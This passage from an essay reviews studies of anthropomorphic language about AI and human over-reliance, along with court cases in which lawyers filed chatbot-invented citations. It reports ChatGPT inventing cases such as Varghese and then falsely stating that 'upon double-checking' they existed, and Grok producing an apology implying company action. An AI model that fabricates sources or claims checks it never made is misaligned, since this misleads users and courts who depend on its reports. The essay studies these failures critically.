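This is the most encouraging result for people who want to describe models as machines. But the video had not noticeably lowered the capacities people attributed to models, so a change in those beliefs is unlikely to explain why its viewers were more careful. They had also learned that a model builds its answer one word at a time and partly at random, which may have prepared them to find a sentence that didn't fit. The narrator also used human terms, saying that models "have learned from countless conversations" and that a mechanism helps them pay attention to context. A better test of the language's effect would give two groups the same explanation of sampling and vary only whether the narrator says that the model knows things.

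Being more discriminating could not have helped viewers much in this study, because a contradictory answer was no more likely to be wrong than a consistent one. Participants answered correctly about 45% of the time in both cases. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is often a good sign of an error, so the same habit would probably be more useful there.

Participants did over-rely on Theta, since they agreed with about 80% of its wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was slightly below chance. However, the researchers had chosen questions on which intuition may mislead people, such as whether the human brain is bigger or smaller than it was 100,000 years ago. Some participants may have agreed with Theta because they already held the same false belief, so their agreement doesn't show whether the advice changed their minds. Colombatto and colleagues could see such changes because they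 recorded each participant's answer before showing the advice.

### Changing only the words

Other experiments have varied how people describe AI systems while keeping the content roughly the same. The effects were mostly small or absent.

In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 people news stories that described models in either human or computational terms. The wording did not change the mental capacities participants attributed to models. On average, they rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants and animals but below that of adults.

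*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust a product more when it is described in human-like language. Emily Bender, one of the researchers, is among the best-known critics of such language for AI, so the team had no obvious wish to find it harmless. They showed 954 people pairs of invented products, such as two apps for diagnosing health problems, with only one product in each pair described in human-like language. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust that product than the other.

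One exception bears on the word "know". In the first of two studies, participants choosing for themselves preferred products described as thinkers, using words such as "know", "believe" and "decide", 56.5% of the time. A split this uneven would rarely occur by chance. But the effect may have depended on which products were described this way, and Inie and colleagues conclude that the combination of product and wording matters more than human-like wording alone. Participants also had to choose one product from each pair, so a preference might reflect only a slight difference in trust.

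In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts. Participants read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions that differed only in how human-like the language was. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after the reading, Hou and colleagues measured participants' views on matters such as whether humans might lose control of AI and whether AI will replace doctors. Their analysis of 815 responses favoured either no effect of wording or a small one.

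To test whether any text could change people's views in a single sitting, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles on the dangers of AI, and that group's views did shift. So participants responded more to what the articles said than to the verbs in them. Years of reading that models "think" could still have an effect that doesn't show up in one session. People's opinions about AI are also only distantly related to whether they check an answer.

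### Voices and the word "I"

A system's design can also make it seem human. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people ask a simulated language model 20 set questions on subjects such as medication, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

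The voice made the system seem more human, but by less than one point on a scale with a maximum of 25. It also led people to rate the answers as more accurate, although the answers were the same. This effect is causal because people were randomly assigned to hear the voice. The voice gave no information about whether an answer was right. The system's use of "I" had no overall effect on either rating, but it raised the perceived accuracy of answers about medication and lowered it for answers about careers.

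Cohn and colleagues also asked participants whether they would check each answer with other sources, which is closer to the practical warning than a rating of trust. Neither the voice nor the use of "I" had an overall effect on what people said. People were more inclined to check answers about health and medication than answers about travel and careers. These were only stated intentions, but they suggest that people consider how much an error could harm them, regardless of how the system sounds.

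*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, which again found that a voice made answers seem more accurate and that the use of "I" had no general effect. Among the 1,530 participants, those aged 18 to 26 found the system less human-like and trusted it less than older people did. This youngest group was more likely to say they would check answers about cooking, but Baby Boomers were more likely to say they would check answers about medication.

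In the 2024 study, people who gave the system higher scores for human-likeness also rated it as much more trustworthy. But competence was one of the five qualities that made up the human-likeness score, so anyone who thought the system competent would tend to give it higher scores on both measures, even if they didn't think it was human.

### Whether attributing knowledge causes trust

The link between attributing intelligence to ChatGPT and taking its advice has the same problem. Believing that ChatGPT knows things may make people accept its advice. Or people may first judge that it is usually right, and so both rate it highly on "knowing" and accept its advice. Colombatto and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They suggest that people take capacities such as knowledge and memory as signs that a system is accurate, and they conclude that attributing intelligence "enhanced trust".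 But they measured only a correlation, which fits either explanation. Participants who often used digital assistants such as Siri also took more of the advice, perhaps because they were used to asking devices for facts.

In Chen and colleagues' second study, people who rated models higher on cognitive capacities again agreed with Theta more often, but ratings of emotional capacities were not clearly related to agreement. Each extra point on the seven-point cognitive scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement. For someone who would otherwise agree 75% of the time, this means agreeing about 78% of the time.

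The companions video raised cognitive ratings without raising reliance, but this does not show that the correlation between the two is not causal. The video raised the ratings by only about half a point. Even if the whole correlation were causal, this would have increased agreement by only about one and a half percentage points, which is too little to detect when the confidence intervals in the table extend about five points either way. The experiment makes it unlikely that a short video has a large effect on reliance through beliefs about minds, but a small effect remains possible. Many repeated messages might also change beliefs more than one video did.

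Some evidence suggests that attributions follow judgements of reliability. Among people who had watched the companions video, those who rated models after working with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not yet used it (5.41 compared with 5.83). The tools group showed a similar difference. Theta's contradictions were visible, and people seem to have taken them as evidence about what models can do. In Colombatto and colleagues' task, where errors were hard to spot, using the advice made no difference to ratings. The difference in the Theta experiment was not clear when all the video groups were combined, so this pattern needs confirming.

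Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots. People trusted more competent chatbots more, but did not see them as more human-like. Warmth and an apparent grasp of the user's state of mind raised both trust and perceived human-likeness. So people can trust a system because it seems competent, without thinking of it as a person, but they can also trust it because it is friendly, which is little evidence that it is accurate.

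If "it knows geography" mainly means "it is usually right about geography", it would be odd to blame that description for people's trust in the system. People who call a bridge safe are more willing to cross it, but getting them to use another word would not change their minds about the bridge. Saying that a system knows things could itself do harm if it led people to trust the system on subjects where nobody has tested it. Someone who has seen an assistant get populations right and concludes that it "knows things" might then accept what it says about a tenancy agreement.

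Researchers could test for this by telling all participants how often a system had been right about geography, say nine times out of ten, and telling only half of them that it "knows a great deal". Participants would then receive its advice on both geography and tenancy law. If the phrase made no difference on either subject, saying that a system knows things would probably express little more than a judgement that it is reliable. If the phrase increased reliance only on law, where participants had not been told the system's record, the critics would have evidence that the word makes people less careful. To show that the extra reliance was excessive, the researchers would also have to measure how often the system was right about law.

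## Invented court citations and asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer

Unlike the participants in those experiments, who lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer, lawyers who accept invented cases from a chatbot can lose money, clients and their reputations. Judges sometimes question them under oath about how it happened, so the court records show in unusual detail what some of them believed about the model and what they failed to check.

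### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year deadline in the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the time limit. Castel (2023), the judge in the case, described Schwartz's search in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

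Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before. He first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and it produced a general answer that cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings, and more cases. ChatGPT described cases that did not exist, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines.

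Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies, so the two lawyers submitted excerpts that also came from ChatGPT.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and the reply was yes. When he asked for its source, according to the transcript in Hackaday (2023), the reply contained an apology for earlier confusion and a statement that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. ChatGPT's output also described the other cases as real.

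This is the best-known case of someone asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer, but it is unclear whether the replies misled Schwartz. In May, he swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before giving the cases to the court. In June, he said that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that Varghese was fake, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

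Schwartz would have avoided all this if he had cited only decisions he had found and read in full. He knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation. He looked for Varghese, could not find it, and let it go to the court anyway. He testified that he had thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", and that it might be unpublished or hard to access. Even the excerpt should have worried him, because it begins with a claim about the death of George Varghese and then turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had refused to let him board an overbooked flight.

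Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools. He wrote that matters would have looked quite different if the two lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's lawyers raised it.

### Filings since then

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database grew from 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 to 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves. A separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination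 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin's quarterly case counts have been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in just over half of the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools, and he does not consider the problem a major one. The recent figures may rise as he finds more cases. Still, lawyers do not seem to be using AI less. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the decline is real, the models' accuracy may explain more of it than any change in what lawyers believe about them.

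Two rulings from February 2026 show how the errors have changed. In one of them, *Opinion and Order*, Failla dealt with Steven Feldman, a lawyer whose brief cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. Feldman said he had given up a legal database because of its cost, and that the tools he used for "cross-checking" had not flagged the errors. When another lawyer sent him a list of the errors, he asked that lawyer to check his next draft too. He then told the court he had behaved better than the lawyers in Mata, and supported this with a quotation that does not appear in that ruling.

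Feldman also promised new "database reconciliation procedures". Failla replied, "Most lawyers simply call this 'conducting legal research.'" After Feldman cited another nonexistent case, Failla entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a decision on the merits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that the client could sue Feldman for malpractice.

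In Fletcher v. Experian, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief attributed nearly all the quotations to real cases. Elrod (2026), who wrote the ruling, observes that AI errors now often take this form. Catching a false quotation from a real case takes longer than catching an invented case such as Varghese, because someone has to open the decision and look for the words instead of just typing the case's name into a free website.

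### Quoting a chatbot about itself

People outside the courts have also treated a chatbot's output as a statement from someone in a position to know. In January 2026, news outlets reported that people had used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of women and girls. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, and CNBC that it was fixing "lapses" in its safeguards. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) explains that xAI had announced nothing of the kind. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and the resulting post included a claim that xAI was reviewing the matter. The news agency Reuters apparently took the post for a company statement, and other outlets adapted the Reuters story, which Reuters later amended.

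The headline "Grok Apologizes" treats a chatbot as something that can take responsibility for harm. But the reporters may have thought, as Ball suggests, that xAI had issued the statement through Grok's account. If so, they were mistaken about who wrote it, and need not have believed that a model can investigate its own failures.

In a complaint against Google the following month, lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage did quote a chatbot on its own training. They alleged that Google had trained Gemini on copyrighted books, and wrote that "Gemini confirmed" that its information about N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season* came from its training data. If a novelist admitted reading a book, that would be good evidence, because people usually remember what they have read. But a model has no list of its training texts, and Ball concludes that Gemini cannot know whether a particular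 book was among them. This may be slightly too strong, since the experiments with Gemma 2 found internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. However, familiarity with a novel's title and characters could come from reviews and summaries.

One of the publishers' law firms replied that the complaint also relies on long passages that Gemini reproduced word for word. These are much better evidence because they do not depend on Gemini being right. Ball suggests that the lawyers may have included the "confession" on purpose, so that Google would have to explain in court how Gemini uses its training data.

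*A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) describes two cases in which users asked chatbots to explain what had gone wrong. In one, people asked Grok why X, Musk's social network, had temporarily banned it, and got inconsistent answers. Musk then wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". In the other, a mother asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" after her son's conversations with it had become manic and delusional. It produced long replies to the effect that it had failed him by encouraging his delusions.

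Williams and Tobin-Miyaji think such replies only resemble error analysis. That seems right about Grok, which apparently had no access to X's reasons. ChatGPT may have been better placed, because if the son's conversation was still part of the text it was processing, it could have picked out the replies that encouraged him, as any careful reader could. But it would have had no record of how its training had made those replies likely.

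### When someone's word is enough

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for telling someone that something is so, and most of what people know rests on it. Suppose Schwartz had asked a colleague about Varghese and she had said she read the decision last week. If she was telling the truth, he could have known from her word alone that the case existed. Thomas Reid held that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. David Hume thought that they also need evidence that such reports are usually true. More recently, Richard Moran has argued that a speaker who tells you something gives you her assurance and so takes responsibility for its truth.

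ChatGPT's reply about Varghese met none of these conditions. The colleague had access to the decision, but Varghese was not on Westlaw for any search to find. ChatGPT wrote "upon double-checking" without having checked. Whether a model can be sincere depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions, and on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view the reply did not even mean anything. ChatGPT also could not be held accountable for the mistake, whereas Castel could fine Schwartz, and a colleague who invented a case would risk her job. A company could accept responsibility for its chatbot's answers, but this would make them more reliable only if it led the company to improve them.

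The reply also came from the model that had invented the case. eDiscovery Today's *Craig Ball Got ChatGPT* (2025) describes an informal test with eight cases that a Wyoming judge could not find. When asked about them, ChatGPT named the judges and summarised the decisions, but it also advised consulting the official opinion or docket.

A little arithmetic shows why such confirmation is nearly worthless. Let R be the claim that a case is real, and let Y be the answer "yes, it is real". Then

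P(R | Y) = P(Y | R) × P(R) / [P(Y | R) × P(R) + P(Y | not-R) × P(not-R)].

Suppose a lawyer thinks that a case has a 50% chance of being real, and that the chatbot, when asked whether a case is real, answers "yes" for 95% of real cases and 90% of invented ones. A "yes" should raise her probability to only about 51%. If she instead finds the case in a database that contains 95% of real cases and appears to contain only 1% of invented ones, her probability should rise to about 99%.

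### Learning from an instrument

This formula doesn't require the source to be a speaker. A thermometer has no beliefs and makes no promises, yet people learn the temperature from it because its reading depends on the temperature. Jim Everett, a researcher at the University of Kent whom Ball interviewed, describes a widespread philosophical view that people can trust only other people and can merely rely on technology. Someone who holds this view can still accept that reliance produces knowledge. If an assistant is nearly always right about capital cities, its user can learn them from it.

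On this view, ChatGPT's reply was a poor check on whether Varghese existed, because it would probably have been the same either way. Asking ChatGPT was like testing a fuel gauge stuck on full by looking at it again. An assistant that searches court records could do better, because what it finds depends on what is in the records. According to Hicks, the Free Law Project builds free tools that help people check AI's legal work in this way.

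The comparison with instruments explains how people can learn from chatbots without settling whether chatbots have minds. But users have to know what an instrument measures and where it stops working. When his tools flagged no problems, Feldman took this as a sign that his citations were correct, although he himself said that the tools did not verify Westlaw citations.

If Reid was right, people are entitled to believe one another without first checking their track records, but they need a track record or other evidence that an instrument works before relying on it. Users who treat a chatbot's fluent answer as testimony may therefore believe it too soon, which is a good reason for the critics' warning. Hume would have seen less of a difference, since he thought that trusting human testimony also requires a track record.

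### Why nobody checked

Schwartz testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine", and Fortune (2023) reports him telling Judge Castel that he thought it was getting the cases from a source he could not access. He had taken it for the wrong kind of tool, and not clearly for a knower. Reminding him that ChatGPT was only a machine would hardly have helped, but telling him that it could make up a citation might have. However, he had an obvious motive to present his mistake as innocent, and Castel did not believe everything he said.

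Ignorance became a weaker explanation as such cases made the news. A lawyer in a 2025 bankruptcy case still claimed not to know that ChatGPT could invent cases, and the judge gave that claim as the first reason for imposing sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Elrod wrote in 2026 that ignorance is "certainly no longer" an excuse. Feldman could not have claimed ignorance for his later filings, because another lawyer had already sent him a list of his false citations. He knew what could go wrong and still filed unchecked work, so haste or carelessness explains his conduct better than a mistaken belief about AI does.

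Checking can also be expensive. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, points out that many Americans who represent themselves cannot afford a lawyer and so depend on cheap AI tools. They may have neither a legal database nor the training to use one. Cost is a poorer excuse for the two lawyers, because Schwartz knew about the free websites and Feldman had correctly cited, in an earlier letter, one of the cases he got wrong.

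LoDuca, by contrast, failed to check because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years who, as a human being, was capable of knowledge. Castel still found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing the brief without reading any of the cases it cited, especially since he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law.

Some people who cite invented cases may not have consulted a chatbot at all. In *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, guestposter (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report about an English prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search. A person skimming search results can copy such a response without forming any view on whether its source knows the law.

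Court records cannot show how often believing that a model knows things leads to carelessness, because they leave out the lawyers who say that ChatGPT "knows the law" and then look up every citation. Controlled studies of checking would answer that question better. But the belief probably does matter when people ask a chatbot about itself. We normally treat people as authorities on what they have read and why they did something, and a user who asks a model "What is your source?" may treat it the same way. A lawyer could be right that an assistant knows a great deal of law and still be wrong to accept its account of where a citation came from.

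## Studies of how carefully people check AI-assisted work

Surveys and experiments can show better than court records how common careless checking is, but checking is hard to observe. As Lee, Sarkar and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), someone who uses AI text without changing a word may have thought hard about it and found nothing to change. Most experimenters therefore plant errors in the AI's advice and count how many people fail to catch. This method is also imperfect, because someone who checks carefully can still miss an error.

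### What workers say they do

Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them. Critical thinking included setting goals and rewriting prompts, as well as comparing the output with other sources.

For each task, participants also rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point of confidence that AI could do the task was associated with about half the odds of thinking critically (regression coefficient −0.69; e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50). Halving the odds reduces a 60% chance to about 43%. Participants were more likely to think critically when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the output.

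The survey asked workers how well AI could do a particular task, and a worker can rate that ability highly without supposing that AI knows anything. General trust in generative AI had no detectable relation to critical thinking, though Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for particular tasks may already have captured its effect. People may also trust AI most with easy tasks, which need less checking.

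Participants who had not thought critically explained why in their own words.

| Reason | Workers who gave it (of 319) |
|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| They found the output hard to inspect, for example because they lacked expertise | 58 |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| They lacked time | 44 |
| The AI's output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
| It was not part of their job | 11 |

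Trust was the most common reason for skipping the check, but it covered several beliefs. One participant had found that ChatGPT "usually gives good answers" to factual questions, which is a judgement about its record. Another thought its information was always truthful. Others doubted their own ability to do the work. Two participants had reasons that did not depend on a mistaken belief about AI. A sales representative with a daily quota had no time to ponder the results, and a marketing copywriter left verification to colleagues.

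All of these findings depend on what people noticed and were willing to report. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, found that existing multiple-choice survey questions did not detect when students had handed their judgement over to AI, and that only open answers and group discussions revealed it.

### Physicians with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers offered half of the physicians the original recommendations and the other half a set with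 deliberate errors in three of the six.

Physicians with the original advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Scores differed this much even though consulting the model was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

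The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, which makes the gap harder to interpret. On the three altered cases, one group could get good advice and the other only bad advice. Even a physician who spotted every error would have lacked the help the first group received. The gap therefore reflects the lack of good advice as well as any failure to reject bad advice.

Given the course, it is unlikely that physicians were misled because they didn't know models make mistakes. Time was short, but both groups had the same amount. Both of the trial's outcomes were diagnostic scores, so they cannot show whether physicians who thought ChatGPT understood medicine were more easily misled.

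A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether information about accuracy would help. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), without being told that the model knew nothing. But the ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians may have relied on those models instead of checking more carefully themselves.

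An AI system's good record can also mislead people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

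Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show how much they contributed to the later errors. The suggestions were only categories on a standard scale, so the study shows that people can over-rely on a system that produces no fluent prose. The difficulty of checking output may also matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that users defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, which fits the answers of the 58 workers who found AI output hard to inspect.

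### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, letting it replace one's own judgement. They contrast this with offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as a calculation, but stays in charge of the rest.

The researchers gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes. In the first study, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

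People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

The figure of 80% exaggerates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because people working alone already got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If participants who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as those working alone, they would have solved about 46 of every 100 puzzles that the chatbot got wrong. They rejected about 20 of its 100 wrong answers, so they gave at least 26 wrong answers that they would otherwise have got right. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would have been wrong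 anyway.

Shaw and Nave define "surrender" by a lack of scrutiny, but they count it whenever someone consults the chatbot and adopts its wrong answer. Across their three studies, people did this 73% of the time when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The count therefore includes some people who didn't surrender, such as someone who works through a puzzle, arrives at the tempting wrong answer, and then sees the chatbot agree.

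The second study, with 485 participants, tested time pressure. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice (72%, compared with 75% without it). An analysis of all three studies gave some evidence that time pressure made people less likely to correct the chatbot successfully, though the size of this effect is very uncertain.

The third study had 450 participants. About half could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. But the study doesn't separate the effects of the rewards and the feedback. Even these participants solved only 46% of the puzzles when the chatbot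 was set to be wrong, compared with 64% when they had no access to it.

Shaw and Nave also measured trust in AI, using three survey questions. In the first study, an increase of one standard deviation in trust went with about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. Unlike the survey of workers, this result links an attitude to what people did. But participants answered the questions after the puzzles, so accepting the chatbot's answers may have led them to report more trust. Trusting a chatbot also differs from believing that it knows things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) connects human-like descriptions of AI with cognitive surrender, but Shaw and Nave's three experiments did not test different descriptions of the chatbot.

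### Giving up on "I don't know"

People can also avoid errors by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text seldom mentions such details, and the model used in the experiments almost always got them wrong.

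In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In another, AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When AI advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI advice.

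In some experiments, participants could gain 10 cents for a correct answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one. When they could choose whether to see the AI's advice, the money led them to ask for it less often. The money also improved their accuracy when AI was available, but they still declined to answer far fewer questions than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know the tool was unreliable, so they may have been relying sensibly on their experience of chatbots, like the people who took advice under ChatGPT's name. The researchers also tried three newer models, which often got these film questions right but all failed on the hardest one.

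With 10 cents to win or lose, answering made sense whenever participants thought they had a better than 50% chance of being right. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants who had AI advice and money at stake had an average confidence of 74 out of 100, but they answered only 17% of the questions correctly. Their decision to answer was reasonable given their confidence, but they were wrong to be so confident. The experiments do not show whether that confidence came from the chatbot's usual record, the wording of its advice, or a belief that it knew about films.

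### Epistemia

Two of these researchers had already proposed an explanation. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc described a condition they call Epistemia, in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating whether a claim is justified. The user gets "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

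Search engines used to return a list of documents, and readers had to decide which ones to believe, whereas a chatbot returns a single finished answer. People often judge claims by how fluently and confidently someone makes them. Jurors in a mock trial, for example, found confident witnesses more credible. These cues are often useful for judging people, because someone who knows a subject can usually talk about it easily. But a model can produce equally fluent text whether or not the text is correct.

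Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that models differ from people at seven stages of judgement: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition (keeping track of one's own uncertainty) and values. They conclude that nothing in a model forms or revises beliefs. This is why they distinguish Epistemia from automation bias. In their view, saying that people trust a system too much assumes that it could deserve trust, and a language model could not.

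Their thesis combines a claim about models with a claim about users, and the claim about models is weaker. For example, they write that models lack metacognition entirely and cannot refrain from answering, yet strengthening Gemma 2's internal signal for unfamiliar names made it decline to answer. The claim about users could be true even if the claim about models is false, since people can mistake a confident witness for an accurate one even though witnesses have beliefs.

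They also hold that Epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate, because users still skip the evaluation. By that standard, a traveller who reads a departure time from a printed timetable has the same problem. Nobody can evaluate the grounds for everything they learn, and accepting a reliable answer usually does no harm. The complaint is more convincing when people have a reason to judge for themselves, such as when they vote or serve on a jury.

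To test whether fluency causes careless checking, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy versions. None of the experiments described in this section did so, and neither did the clinical studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* identified. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) came closer by having people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. Evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, which let well-written wrong answers pass. But checking the answers had also become a burden, so the evaluators may have judged by style because judging the substance took too much work.

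The Theta experiment gives better evidence about coherence, one part of plausibility, because participants favoured consistent answers although those answers were no more likely to be right.

### Illusions of understanding in science

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised a similar concern about scientists in the journal *Nature* in 2024. They argued that AI could help scientists produce more while understanding less, and described three illusions that might keep them from noticing. A biologist whose model predicts the shapes of proteins may think she understands why proteins fold as they do. A psychologist who replaces human participants with simulated ones may think he is exploring every promising hypothesis when he is exploring only those the simulation can test. Either may also think the tool is neutral, although it reflects the data and choices of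 the people who built it.

These illusions can arise even if the tool is accurate and really knows things. Messeri and Crockett drew on research suggesting that people overestimate their own understanding of something when others around them understand it. The head of a laboratory could have the same illusion about statistics a colleague worked out for her. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites Messeri and Crockett for the further risk that a general-purpose model will seem competent at everything.

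Later experiments fit part of this account. Shaw and Nave found that access to AI raised people's confidence even when its advice was bad, as did Marcoccia and colleagues. However, people can be confident in an answer without believing they understand the subject, and the participants were not scientists doing research.

There is also evidence that people learn less when they use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained. It says calculators, spreadsheets and search engines saved time without such a loss. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a 2026 commentary, suggests a reason for the difference. People can look up the rules of arithmetic that a calculator follows, but they can't inspect a model's sources in the same way, and they use models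 for work that exercises critical thinking. But the commentary calls research on how models affect thinking "very new and preliminary", which seems fair.

### When it is rational to check less

Many of these experimenters deliberately gave wrong advice, often about half the time. An assistant that is right far more often needs less checking. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best policy. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw says the main issue is calibration, which here means knowing whether AI is helping you think or thinking for you.

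Ibrahim and colleagues describe models of reliance in which people weigh how likely the AI is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A simple version compares the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. A check is worth making if

c < p × d × L,

where c is the cost of the check, p is the probability of an error, d is the probability that the check catches it, and L is the loss if nobody does.

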